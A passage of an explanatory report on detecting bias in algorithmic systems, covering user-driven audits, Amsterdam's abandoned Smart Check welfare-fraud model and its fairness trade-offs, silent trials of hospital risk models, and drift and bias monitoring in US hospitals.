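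In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers argue that policies relying on human review therefore fall short. An organisation's records showing that staff rarely overrule a tool are also weak evidence that it is unbiased, since people in this experiment would rarely have overruled a biased one either.

### What groups of users have found

Groups of users have nevertheless found problems that experts missed. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases of what they call everyday algorithm auditing, in which people investigate a system they encounter in ordinary use. They also describe a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". It had looked for the kinds of bias it knew about, which apparently did not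 include religious bias.

However, these cases are a biased sample. The researchers started with well-known examples and looked for more in news reports and on social media, so they were bound to find audits that had attracted attention. The cases show that users can discover bias, but not how often they miss it.

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) make the related point in *End-User Audits* that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of. They built IndieLabel, a tool that lets people without technical training examine Perspective API, a widely used system that scores how toxic text is. After a user rates a small number of comments, the tool uses ratings from people with similar views to estimate how that user would rate the rest, and shows where Perspective API's scores differ. A few minutes of rating can produce a comparison across thousands of comments, although most of it rests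 on estimated ratings. According to Stanford HAI's *DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits*, the group found problems that experts had already identified, as well as others nobody had flagged.

The results depend on who takes part. DeVos and colleagues studied how individual users search for harmful behaviour. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that research of this kind suggests users are guided largely by their own experience of prejudice, which helps to explain why Black participants in the facial-expression experiment noticed more. A group of testers will therefore tend to overlook forms of bias that none of them has encountered.

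Deng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with WeAudit, a tool for checking systems that generate images from text. It shows results for different prompts side by side, and lets users discuss and verify each other's findings. In a trial, 45 users filed 164 reports, 74% of them based on comparisons. One harm became visible only when a user compared results for Pakistani and Indian people. But the reports clustered around race and gender, the most familiar kinds of bias. Deng and colleagues also warn that having users verify reports by majority can override minority perspectives. If the participants in the facial-expression experiment had voted, for example, the majority would have found nothing wrong with the training data.

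This process still needs careful people when AI assistants help with it. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave 71 auditors AI agents to help them audit a shopping chatbot. The agents suggested tests, assessed the chatbot's answers and drafted reports. The auditors found more failures with this help but often accepted the agents' assessments with little change, much as the people screening job applicants had done.

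### Complaints as evidence

Twitter's cropping was easy for users to investigate because anyone could upload two faces, see the result within seconds and post it where thousands of others could try a variation. Most systems that make decisions about people don't let them run such comparisons. A rejected job applicant, like a tester in an acceptance session, sees only one result. Even someone who suspects bias usually cannot distinguish it from an ordinary mistake or a correct decision.

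Pooling reports can partly fix this. Small business owners who suspected the review site Yelp of penalising those who did not buy advertising compared their experiences on its forums. Booking.com users had few ways to contact each other and mostly acted alone when hotel ratings looked wrong. A researcher who had noticed the problem as an ordinary user later ran a formal audit to get firmer evidence.

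The number of complaints is a poor measure of bias, because it depends on how many people notice an error and report it. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 100 people in group A and 200 in group B. If 20% of those in group A complain but only 5% in group B do, the organisation receives 20 complaints from A and 10 from B. Group A appears to be worse off, although the system made twice as many errors about group B. People who do not speak the language well or who fear losing a benefit may be especially unlikely to complain, so complaint counts can easily hide a system's bias against them.

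A complaint is most useful as a hypothesis to test. Twitter's second study tested users' claims on random pairs of photos. An organisation can also check a random sample of decisions about people who did not complain, to estimate each group's error rate without relying on complaints.

As in acceptance testing, a report is more useful if it records the input and output so that someone else can repeat the test. The four practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted reports to include both, and also wanted to know what auditors had tried without finding a problem. Ordinary complaint forms rarely collect information about tests that found no problem, since people do not write in when a system treats them correctly.

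*Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people in which an invitation to give feedback was associated with greater trust in the system. A feedback button may therefore make users less suspicious, even if nobody reads their feedback.

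## Amsterdam's welfare model and the pilot that stopped it

Welfare applicants can't compare their treatment with a stranger's the way Twitter's users compared photos, so the city of Amsterdam had to look for bias in its welfare model. It had good reason to, because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. This emerged in 2019, the same year Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists who gained access to the system, reports that the city followed nearly every recommendation for responsible AI.

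In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the city's enforcement staff, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and they can delay the applicant's money. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

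### How the model chose applications

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff could see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and postcode. It also dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

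The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

Because of this difference, a decision threshold that looks sensible on past investigations can flag far too many people once the model is in use. As in the tax example, a model with unchanged error rates wrongly flags more cases when fewer deserve investigation. With a false positive rate of 30%, it would wrongly flag 150 of 1,000 training cases if half deserved investigation, but 279 of 1,000 ordinary applications if only 70 did.

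### The test without consequences

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no effect on the applicants. This was close to a silent trial, except that it used past applications.

The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found roughly the opposite pattern, in which Dutch people and women were more likely to be investigated needlessly. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

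Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The article does not identify the set of applications the figures come from, but the gap in false positive share is 29%, which fits the result of the consequence-free test. The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Those rates are so high that the sample was almost certainly not representative of ordinary applicants, so the table is useful for comparing the two groups but not for estimating how many people the model would flag in normal use.

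As in the invented tax example, which group is worse off depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation is the main harm, and that each group should bear the same amount of it. It rejected the false discovery rate on the grounds that this rate measures the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. The choice was also practical, because investigators needed to check only the people the model had flagged.

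However, equal false positive shares can leave innocent people in different groups with unequal risks of being flagged. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group who did nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group in the table, the city would have counted it as fair. But an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, against 28% for an innocent Dutch applicant, because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group was innocent according to the city's labels.

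### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. It gave more weight to Western applicants who deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the other two combinations. In the standard version of this technique, the weight is

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both

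Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, and investigators judged 60% of the non-Western cases and 45% of the Western ones worth investigating.

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western (400 cases) | 240 × 0.85 = 204 | 160 × 1.225 = 196 |
| Western (600 cases) | 270 × 1.133 = 306 | 330 × 0.891 = 294 |

After weighting, 51% of each group counts as worth investigating, so assets and addresses are less useful to the model as stand-ins for nationality. This repairs the data if the original difference came from prejudiced caseworkers, but teaches the model something false if the difference was real. The city could not easily tell which was the case because its labels were subjective.

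Reweighting nearly closed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry on the national Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city corrected the model only for migration background. As a side effect, Lighthouse Reports found, the false positive rate for full-time parents, already higher than for other applicants, moved further from the rate for those applicants. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for migrants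 as a whole might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

### What the incompatibility theorem rules out

Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs "mathematically guaranteed" and compares them to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The mathematics is sound, but it supports a weaker claim.

It grew out of an argument about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reporters showed that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for the black defendants in the data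 and 39% for the white ones.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the share of a group that deserves a flag its base rate, p. Call the share of flags that are correct the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is one minus the false discovery rate. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the innocent share of the group, 1 − p, gives

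FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect classifier can't give them the same PPV, FNR and false positive rate, apart from trivial cases. According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), equalising all three requires either equal base rates or a model that separates the two kinds of case perfectly.

Suppose that, for both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the Amsterdam model's flags had been right 63% of the time and the model had missed half of the cases that deserved a flag. With base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, the formula gives false positive rates of 26% and 44%, almost exactly the figures in the table. Most of that gap could therefore follow from the difference in recorded base rates. That does not make the gap harmless, because the base rates come from the same subjective labels.

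Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. Their first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that in each group, 70% of the people given a score of 0.7 turn out to deserve a flag. The second is that people who deserve a flag have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who don't deserve one. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

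*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) gives a simplified proof based on averages. A calibrated score averages p, the group's base rate, across the whole group. If innocent people's scores average a and deserving people's scores average 1 − b, then (1 − p)a + p(1 − b) = p, so a = b × p/(1 − p). Two groups with different base rates can have the same a and b only if both are zero, which means the model never errs.

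Neither result implies that reducing one gap must widen another. Suppose better information had halved the original model's false positives in both groups and changed nothing else:

| Measure | Original gap | Gap after halving false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |
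| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 14.8 points |

Four gaps shrink and none grows. The theorem is about whether all the gaps can reach zero, and it allows large reductions short of that.

The city's preferred measure is also more compatible with the others than the whack-a-mole comparison suggests. If a model flagged 30% of each group and a third of those flags were wrong, the selection rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share (10%) would all be equal across groups, whatever the base rates. The false positive rates would differ, at 19% and 25% for the two base rates in Amsterdam.

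The journalists' description fits this case. Reweighting gave the model no new information about applicants, so it mostly redistributed flags. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than those on Dutch applicants. If the corrected model dropped the weakest flags on non-Dutch applicants and added weaker ones on Dutch applicants, the difference in reliability would widen.

Another method is to set a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which a lower threshold for the second group makes its false positive rate equal to the first group's, at 26.9%. In Amsterdam, this would have meant using nationality to decide whom to investigate, which the city had set out to avoid. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the conflict in the theorem by applying the two conditions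 to separate outputs. It requires calibration from the scores and equal error rates from the yes-or-no decisions based on them.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city let the corrected model screen real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register entry lists April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. Enforcement staff first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

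The nationality gap reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and investigations were about as likely to find something as they had been when caseworkers decided whom to investigate.

The city's own evaluation was more favorable. Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, a summary on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method and that false positives fell. These accounts can't both be right about the same measure, because more investigations with an unchanged success rate must mean more needless ones. The journalists' version seems more reliable, since they worked from the pilot's counts of correct and incorrect flags, but they depended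 on the city for those counts. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' code and returned totals. When the city re-ran parts of the analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

The evaluation did not establish whether the model discriminated. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

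### Could the reversal be chance?

"Inconclusive" may be a fairer description than "biased". The Lighthouse Reports article gives the 22% difference between women and men but not the number of people it is based on. The size of the pilot allows a rough check, shown in the table for an assumed 800 men and 800 women.

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Chance of a gap this large if the model treats both alike |
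|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 16% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 3% |

The gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model wrongly flagged about 18% of all male applicants. Its wrong flags alone would then be roughly three times the total number of people caseworkers flagged. That is possible, given that investigations rose, but if the increase was smaller, the gap could easily be due to chance.

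The city shared results for eight demographic groupings, which adds to the doubt. If eight independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 34%. These comparisons also overlap, since a non-Western person without Dutch citizenship can count in two of them, so several reversals together are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be.

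A longer pilot would have helped. If the true rates were 10% and 12.2%, the city would need about 3,200 people of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is four times as many applications as it had. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months, which might have been about enough. But no pilot of any length could have met the alderman's condition, because a sample can't exclude discrimination with certainty. A limit agreed beforehand, such as a maximum gap in percentage points, would have given the team a test that a fair model could pass.

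### Possible causes of the reversal

If the reversal was real, the reweighting is probably the best explanation for the nationality gap. The city set the weights to cancel a pattern in 3,400 old cases. If that pattern was weaker among people who applied in 2023, the same weights would overcorrect and shift flags towards Dutch applicants, as in the pilot. The reweighting explains the gap between men and women less well, because the city had not corrected for gender. Comparing the original and corrected models on the pilot's applications would help test this explanation. The city supplied results for both versions, but the journalists' article does not report that comparison.

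A change in who applied may have contributed, because the pilot took place more than a year after the last application in the earlier test. The mismatch between past investigations and ordinary applicants is a weaker explanation, because it was already present in the earlier test and so can't by itself account for the pilot's opposite result.

The threshold was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports infers this from the large number of false positives relative to missed cases, and notes that the city could easily have raised it. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations. Changing the threshold can also change the gap between groups, because groups may differ in how many people score just above it, but there is no particular reason to expect the gap to reverse.

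Subjective labels are harder to rule out as an explanation. The pilot's pattern, with more needless flags for Dutch people and women, resembles the one the city had found among its caseworkers. Enforcement staff may have found fault more readily with the files of non-Dutch people and men. They would then have recorded more of the flags on those groups as correct and more of the flags on Dutch people and women as mistakes, whether a model or a caseworker had raised them. This is speculative, and the first test, in which investigators also decided which flags were correct, produced the opposite result. For this explanation to hold, the two sets of investigators must have judged differently, perhaps because only the second set's decisions affected anyone.

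### The missing comparison with caseworkers

The city could have narrowed down these causes if caseworkers had screened the same applications independently. Accounts differ on whether they did. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the register entry, staff checked an application after the model had labelled it, which supports Lighthouse Reports' account. Such a check can reveal wrong flags, but not whom a caseworker would have flagged instead.

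Without that comparison, the city could only judge the pilot against caseworkers' results from an earlier period, with different applicants. It could not tell whether Dutch people and women fared worse under the model than they would have under the old process that summer.

Either of two changes to the design would have preserved the baseline. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers and the other half to the model. Or caseworkers could have recorded a decision on every application before seeing the model's label, which takes more staff time but compares the two on the same people. Neither method would reveal errors that both the caseworkers and the model missed. To find those, investigators would have to look into a random sample of applications that nobody had flagged, which would subject people to scrutiny for the sake of statistics.

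### Two readings of the failure

One reading is that the safeguard worked. The pilot was in effect an acceptance test under real conditions, and the city rejected the model after 1,600 applications. De Koning had described the approach as seeing whether the model would work rather than insisting that it must. Few of the organisations discussed so far have responded to a bias test by abandoning a system they had spent years on.

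The other reading is that years of unusually careful work failed to predict the result. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) emphasises that the model passed the test phase after some adjustment and then failed in the real world. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The pilot that revealed the failure also put some applicants through needless investigations.

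Both readings are defensible, but the second points to a test the city apparently skipped. It had tested the original model on applications without consequences, found a problem and changed the model. Lighthouse Reports describes no such test of the changed model on new applications before the pilot began. That test might well have shown the same reversal without exposing anyone to an investigation, although it would have needed more than 1,600 cases to be convincing.

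Better testing would not have answered some critics' objections. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart thought it illegitimate to judge people by data on past behaviour, even if the errors were spread evenly across groups. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

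After the pilot, the city went back to using its caseworkers. It had found before the pilot that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. For that reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

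## Hospital risk models, silent trials and drift

Amsterdam corrected its model and then went straight to a pilot with real consequences. Some hospitals run a silent trial, also called shadow mode, before such a pilot. The model scores patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them never see the scores.

The method suits hospitals because many outcomes, such as pneumonia within 30 days of an operation, become known whether or not the model flags the patient. Analysts can then count the cases the model missed, which Amsterdam couldn't do for applications that nobody investigated. But the selective labels problem returns if detecting the outcome requires a test that clinicians order for only some patients.

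### The steps of a silent trial

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that predicts pneumonia after surgery. A silent trial would go roughly like this:

1. The hospital freezes the model and its decision threshold, and writes down the largest gap between groups it will accept.
2. Engineers connect the model to live records, so that it scores each patient at the moment when clinicians would use the score. They store the scores where the treating staff can't open them.
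3. Staff treat everyone as usual.
4. The hospital waits for the outcomes. For a patient who has surgery on the last day of the trial, that takes another 30 days.
5. Analysts match scores to outcomes, calculate the error rates for each group and compare them with the limit. Only then does the hospital decide whether anyone should see a score.

Live records differ from archived ones. A blood result in the archive, for example, may not have been available when the model ran at six in the morning. If one group's results tend to arrive late, the model will make more errors about that group, and a test on archived data may not reveal this. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* therefore lists the reliable arrival of inputs among the things a silent trial tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*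 adds performance in subgroups and how often the model is run on patients it was not built for.

Lana Tikhomirov, Melissa McCradden and colleagues reviewed published silent trials from around the world and found that methods and measures varied greatly, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. No formal guidelines exist, so a hospital can complete a silent trial without comparing any groups. The reviewers are now developing guidance and want silent trials to become mandatory.

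### A kidney model that failed its first trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. The swelling occurs because urine doesn't drain properly. In many infants it goes away, but others need surgery, and finding out which can take years of ultrasound scans and some painful, invasive tests.

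The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on past cases kept out of training. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery gets a higher score than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, the AUROC fell to 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney.

The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, against 61), the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped, raising the AUROC to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which was jpeg for the training images and png for the new ones. Converting the new images to jpeg before the model read them raised the AUROC to 0.85.

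The team then retrained the model on the old and new cases together and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUROC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but it also flagged 46% of those that didn't, and about 80% of its flags were wrong. The team had set the threshold to miss few cases because they considered a missed obstruction especially harmful.

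The format problem affected every patient in the trial, so it wasn't bias, but it could easily have become bias in a larger network. If only the clinics in one part of a city had sent PNG files, the model would have failed mainly for the people who live there.

### How much the kidney trial said about bias

Kwong and colleagues checked the final model by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postcode, but not by race. They grouped postcodes by first letter only, and all of Toronto shares one letter, so these groups are a poor substitute for data on income or ethnicity.

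The paper concludes that the model was safe for every group because it caught more than 90% of the kidneys needing surgery in each. It caught 100% of those from girls, but the second trial included only six. A model that catches 60% of such kidneys on average would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. The paper gives the confidence interval for girls as 100% to 100%, which is far too narrow for six cases.

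The false alarms varied more between groups. The researchers write that the model correctly cleared more than half of the healthy kidneys in all groups, but their figures show 48% for children with swelling on the left and 60% for those with swelling on the right. A difference between left and right kidneys raises little concern about fairness, but the trial would have had trouble detecting a difference of this size between small ethnic groups. Although the silent trial was very good at exposing a broken model, it provided little evidence about gaps between groups.

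Even much larger organisations can have too few cases to compare groups reliably. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals across the country, but women account for only about 3,700 of the operations studied there each quarter. Roughly 1% of surgical patients die within 30 days, and the rate is lower for women, so a quarterly estimate of the share of women's deaths that the model missed is based on fewer than 40 deaths. Telling a 20% miss rate among women from a 10% miss rate among men would take about 130 deaths among women, close to a year's worth. A single hospital could take decades to record that many, so it would do better to pool its results with other hospitals or compare groups on a more common outcome.

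### What happens once clinicians see the scores

A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the scores, or whether they will respond differently for different groups, because nobody uses the scores during the trial. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent deployment cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload. To measure these effects, hospitals need a further study in which clinicians see the scores.

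Showing the scores creates a second difficulty, because the treatment that follows can change the outcome analysts later use as the ground-truth label. This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, 100 would get pneumonia without extra care. The model flags 200 people in each group, including 80 of those 100. After release, staff give flagged patients preventive treatment. It prevents 60 cases in group A but only 20 in group B, where patients get it later.

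| | Silent trial, either group | After release, group A | After release, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases recorded | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, missed by the model | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The model is equally good for both groups, and its predictions have not changed. But in the records it now appears to have become worse for everyone and to be much worse for group A, the group getting better care. A monitoring team that trusted these figures would look for the fault in the wrong place.

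Retraining on the new records could then harm patients. Only 10% of the flagged patients in group A got pneumonia, so a new model would rate similar patients as low risk. It would flag fewer of them, and those it missed would not get the treatment that had kept the earlier patients well.

Using a model's scores in care can also make its wrong predictions look right. In the Toronto study, the label was whether the child had an operation, and during the silent trial surgeons made that decision without seeing the model's scores. If they could see them, a high score might persuade them to operate, and the prediction would then be counted as correct. A model that wrongly scored one group too high could therefore look accurate for that group.

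*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should treat a medical model as something done to patients and judge it by their outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial. A hospital could show clinicians the scores for a random half of patients. The other half would still provide outcome labels unaffected by the scores, and comparing outcomes between the two halves within each patient group would show whether the model benefits that group. But once there is good evidence that the scores help, it is hard to justify hiding them from any patient's doctor.

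### Ten years of surgical predictions

A silent trial lasts months, while a hospital may use a model for a decade. Davis and colleagues did the longest study of how fairness changes over such a period, using data from 1.74 million operations at VA facilities between 2013 and 2023. They built three models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models were based on a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons offers to surgeons and patients.

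The researchers trained the models on operations from 2013 and measured their performance in each quarter from 2014 on. They compared Black with white patients and women with men, using self-reported race and sex. Other racial groups were too small to analyse by quarter. The models did not use race as an input. Because the researchers ran the models on past records, the scores did not affect anyone's treatment, and the labels are free of the distortion described above.

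The measures included accuracy, the rates of missed cases and false alarms, and calibration, which is the match between predicted and observed risk. All except calibration depend on a decision threshold, which for readmission was a predicted risk of 8.8%.

All three models got worse over the decade, and the readmission model changed most. One likely reason is that readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. A model calibrated to the old rate will overestimate risk and put more patients over the threshold, so it raises more false alarms but also identifies more of the true cases. The readmission model fit this pattern, as its accuracy fell while the share of readmissions it identified rose.

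The gaps between groups didn't all move together:

- The readmission model's accuracy declined by similar amounts for Black and white patients, so this gap stayed about the same.
- The pneumonia model's accuracy declined for both but further for Black patients. They had started about one point ahead, so the decline apparently erased their lead and then left them behind.
- The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three models.

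In 2013 the models were already 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women, who have fewer complications, so the growing gap favoured women. But at the start the pneumonia model also missed a larger share of women's cases than men's, by 18 points, and the readmission model did so by 14. As in the tax example, the group with the higher accuracy also had more missed cases. A hospital that monitored accuracy alone would have concluded that the models worked less well for men.

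Some comparisons were too imprecise to be useful. The initial gap between women and men in the share of deaths caught could have been anywhere from 22 percentage points against women to 21 in their favour. The researchers also tested many trends without adjusting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. They call the study exploratory, which seems right.

### Whether updating closed the gaps

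Davis and colleagues then repeated the ten-year analysis, this time updating the models. Software monitored each model's calibration across all patients and raised an alarm when it worsened. A statistical test then selected the smallest correction that would help: shifting every score by the same amount, rescaling the scores or adjusting them along a curve. These corrections, called recalibration, leave the underlying model unchanged, whereas full retraining rebuilds it from newer cases. Over the decade, the death model needed two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

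Updating helped overall performance more than it helped fairness.

| Model and comparison | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Gap stable | Gap still stable |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Gap opened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Gap widened | Gap returned almost to its initial size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | Gap widened | Gap widened less |
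| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Gap widened | No detectable effect on the gap |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Gap narrowed | Gap stayed near its initial size |

In the last row, the gap narrowed without updates because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed the same. The updates corrected the predictions for men, so the gap remained, which is arguably not a failure. Few patients would prefer a narrower gap achieved through worse predictions, so a monitoring team should look at each group's own performance as well as the difference between them.

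The repairs mostly helped men because men had 91% of the operations, and a correction fitted to all patients at once is in effect fitted to the largest group. Shifting or rescaling every score leaves patients in the same order, so it can't help if the model has become worse at identifying which Black patients are at risk. For readmission, updating restored accuracy and calibration, but the model then identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013.

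A hospital could recalibrate each group separately. Doing this by race would add to the score an attribute that the researchers had left out. Full retraining could correct more than recalibration because it lets the model learn new relationships, but it also exposes the model to corrupted labels once clinicians are using the scores. Davis and colleagues didn't test either approach. Their results support back-to-back testing of every update, with someone deciding whether the overall improvement justifies any gap that grows.

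Drift in a model already in use is harder to interpret. The Veterans Health Administration applies a risk score to patients nationwide, and *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that the proportion of people the score correctly classified as high-risk fell from 1.8% to 1.4% over the study period. The score may have become less accurate, but some of the decline could also have occurred because staff used the score to help people who would otherwise have become ill.

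Published examples of hospitals doing this kind of monitoring are rare. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after the development stage. They found 18 that qualified, and only some of those followed a model in live use. Radiology dominated the live evidence. The search excluded internal hospital reports, so hospitals may well do more monitoring than the published studies show.

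### How many hospitals check for bias

In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 survey. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive adds that these evaluations used the hospital's or health system's own data and were more common in hospitals with high profit margins, hospitals that built their own models and members of larger health systems.

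*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same survey, found that 44% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for bias in 2023 and another 29% had checked some or a few. These results suggest a milder reading than that of news reports, which took the 44% to mean that most hospitals ignored bias. By 2024, the share checking all or most had risen to 57%, while the share checking any had barely changed, at 74%. That year, 71% checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of them after release.

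The improvement was very uneven.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Checked all or most models for bias, 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 57% |
| Members of a hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| 400 beds or more | 45% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 41% | 52% |
| Small, remote "critical access" hospitals | 41% | 47% |
| Using the leading supplier of patient-record software | 45% | 64% |
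| Using another supplier | 42% | 45% |

Independent hospitals made almost no progress, and the gap between them and system members grew from 16 points to 31. Independent hospitals probably need a local check the most, because they often buy a model designed for a different patient population.

Even the higher figures need caution. The survey counted an evaluation on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital in a large chain could answer yes based on a test done mostly on city patients. It gave comparing false positives across races as one example of a bias check, but did not ask which groups a hospital had compared, whether it found a gap or what it did next. About half the hospitals responded. The respondent was usually the chief information officer or whoever knew most about the hospital's technology, yet 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models for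 bias. Only about 5% said that nobody had. If the best-informed person doesn't know about a check, it probably had little influence on whether the hospital kept using the model.

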